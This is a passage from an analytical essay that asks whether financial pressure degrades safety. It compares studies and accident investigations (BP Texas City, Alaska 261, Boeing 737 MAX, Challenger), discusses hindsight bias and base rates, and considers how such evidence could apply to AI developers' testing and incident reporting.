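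Findings on debt and safety are also mixed. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2003 study in which Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

### Four accidents and their warning signs

Statistical studies measure average effects across many companies. Official investigations of single accidents can explain one company's decisions in detail, and they show how much of this outsiders could have known before the accident.

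| Accident | Public beforehand | Came out afterwards | What investigators blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP Texas City refinery, March 2005: 15 deaths | Cost-cutting after BP merged with Amoco; deaths at the refinery in 2004 | Missed chances to replace an outdated vent system; a staff survey that recorded fear of a catastrophe | Cost-cutting, too little investment and production pressure, along with poor safety management |
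| Alaska Airlines 261, January 2000: 88 deaths | Strong profits and growth; few outsiders would have known of a federal investigation into its Oakland maintenance base | Much longer gaps between greasing a critical part; a 1997 check that found the part worn to its limit | Insufficient greasing, and longer maintenance intervals that the regulator had approved |
| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019: 346 deaths | Rivalry with Airbus; faster production; factory delays | Flight-control software that relied on one sensor; a discount promised to an airline if its pilots needed simulator training | Design and certification failures; a congressional committee also blamed cost, schedule and competition |
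| Space shuttle *Challenger*, January 1986: 7 deaths | Ambitious launch targets; repeated delays; a cold forecast | Earlier damage to the booster seals; engineers' objections the night before | A flawed launch decision and a dangerous joint, with schedule pressure as a contributor |

**BP.** The US Chemical Safety Board came closest to blaming money. It traced problems at the refinery to cost cuts and production pressure from BP's top executives, who had ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs after the merger. Cohn and Wardlaw also mention a decision not to replace a worn valve. But BP made more than $15 billion in profit in 2004, so it was not short of cash. Its executives may have wanted to please investors who expected savings from the merger, or just preferred lower costs.

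The refinery's rate of ordinary injuries was low before the explosion, and the board criticised BP for treating that rate as a measure of overall safety. The number of falls and cuts is weak evidence of whether a tower full of fuel might overflow. Texas City would probably have looked fairly safe in Cohn and Wardlaw's injury data.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a screw mechanism in the tail of an Alaska Airlines plane had failed because mechanics had not greased it enough. The airline had gradually extended the time between greasings to eight months. It may have done this to save money and keep planes in the air, but the NTSB did not list a financial motive as a cause. Airlines also extend intervals when they think a part wears slowly, which would be product reasoning. Alaska's parent company made more than $120 million in both 1998 and 1999, so we would have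 expected fewer accidents than usual based on Rose's results.

**Boeing.** Investigators with different jobs reached different conclusions about the 737 MAX. Indonesia's safety agency, which examined the first crash, focused on the aircraft's design, certification, maintenance and crew actions. In 2020 a US House committee went further and described "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo.

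The committee's phrase combines two motives, competition and a shortage of money. Competition explains the programme better. Boeing made over $10 billion in 2018, and another year of cash would not have removed competition from the Airbus A320neo. Without Airbus, Boeing might never have updated the old 737 so quickly. The promised discount is more direct evidence of a financial incentive. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training, so Boeing had a reason to play down new software that pilots might have to learn about. But the discount doesn't show that Boeing would have acted differently with more cash.

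**Challenger.** NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised to fly the shuttle often and cheaply. It made nine flights in 1985 and planned 24 a year by 1990. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that this schedule had strained the whole programme. Diane Vaughan, whose idea of structural secrecy Zhu applied to AI safety frameworks, later argued that NASA and its contractor had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal, and that managers had not knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule.

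In all four cases, outsiders could see some of the commercial or political setting, but the technical problem was mostly hidden. Someone following Boeing in early 2018 would have known that it was in a hurry, but not that one faulty sensor could repeatedly push the plane's nose down. People following an AI developer are in a similar position when they can see its funding round and its rival's launch date but not its test results.

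### Hindsight and base rates

These warning signs look more impressive now than they did at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read an account of a historical event and some were told how it ended. Those who knew the ending thought it had been more predictable than the others did, and they mostly didn't realise that knowing it had affected their judgment.

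The same signs were present in cases without a comparable disaster. Airbus was racing Boeing and increasing its production too, but the A320neo had no similar crashes. Exxon and Chevron also promised investors savings from mergers around 2000, but none of their refineries had an explosion as deadly as the one at Texas City. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch.

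Cases without an accident are therefore essential evidence, as the *Challenger* commission showed. On the night before the launch, engineers argued that cold weather was dangerous for the booster seals. Among earlier flights with damaged seals, temperature seems to make little difference, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common in the cold. Only three of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above had damage, while all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below did.

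The same mistake affects claims about money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose outsiders check 1,000 factories for three signs: recent cost cuts, a tight schedule and complaints from staff. Over ten years, ten of the factories have a major accident.

| | Major accident | No major accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signs | 8 | 297 | 305 |
| Fewer signs | 2 | 693 | 695 |
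| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 305 factories with all three signs, 297 (97%) had no major accident. The signs are still useful, because a factory with all three is about nine times as likely to have an accident as one without. But someone who reads only the ten accident reports, eight of which show all three signs, may overestimate how well the signs predict disaster.

Investigations can make the bias worse, because investigators search much harder after an accident. Suppose a full inquiry would find a memo about saving money at 90% of factories that had an accident and 80% of those that didn't. The memo would be only about 1.1 times as likely at a factory that had an accident, so it would be almost useless for explaining one. It seems damning because nobody reads the files of the factories that had no accident.

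Lawyers in the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI may find messages about launch dates and revenue. To judge how much such messages explain the alleged harm, a reader would also want to see messages from launches that harmed nobody.

### Applying these results to AI developers

The studies make it more plausible that financial pressure affects safety decisions at AI developers. AI safety work has the features that Cohn and Wardlaw think make safety spending easy to cut. Its benefits come late and are hard to measure, and if it works, nothing goes wrong. AI developers also have fewer inspectors than large airlines and mostly lack the unions that seemed to protect workers in Caskey and Ozel's study, so financial pressure might affect them more.

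But even a large change in a company's finances usually went with only a 5% to 15% change in accidents or injuries. An effect of that size matters across an industry but would be almost impossible to notice in a single decision. These results therefore give little support to a confident claim that a company released a particular AI model early because of money.

These studies are also a reason to look beyond companies that are running out of cash. In Caskey and Ozel's study, the risk was higher at companies that had barely reached a target, and in Madsen's, it was higher at airlines close to their profit goals. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, analysts will publish quarterly forecasts for it, and an investigator could check whether it shortens safety tests in quarters when it barely meets those forecasts. But with only four quarters a year, a reliable answer would take a long time,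 even if Anthropic published its test dates.

The research methods are harder to transfer, because they depend on records that don't exist for AI. American employers have to log injuries under a common definition, and government inspectors can check the logs. The NTSB investigates every airline crash in the United States and publishes its findings, whether or not anyone sues. AI developers mostly investigate their own incidents, and databases such as the OECD's rely heavily on news reports, which probably cover famous companies more thoroughly.

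Voluntary reports can also be misleading. Rose studied hazardous events that did not become accidents, such as near-collisions, and found that large airlines reported more of these incidents when they were more profitable. She warned that safety-conscious airlines might report a higher share of their incidents. An AI developer that publishes every failure could look more dangerous than one that hides its failures. California's new incident reports may help if the state applies one definition to every developer.

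Another obstacle is the number of incidents needed to detect an effect. Suppose developers under financial pressure have 10% more incidents than others that do the same amount of work. An investigator would need about 3,500 incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if the incidents were all independent and developers reported every one. Minor failures might eventually reach that number, but the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent would not, and Texas City is a reason not to use minor failures to predict catastrophes.

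Injury studies also measure injuries and infer from them that managers had been less careful. With AI, outsiders can sometimes observe the decision itself, such as a shorter test or a weaker promise, but they rarely know whether it made anyone less safe. The closest equivalent to Cohn and Wardlaw's method would be to compare planned and actual testing times at several developers after an outside event changed the finances of only some of them. A sudden change in the oil price could be such an event if it affected one developer's main investors but not its rivals' funding.
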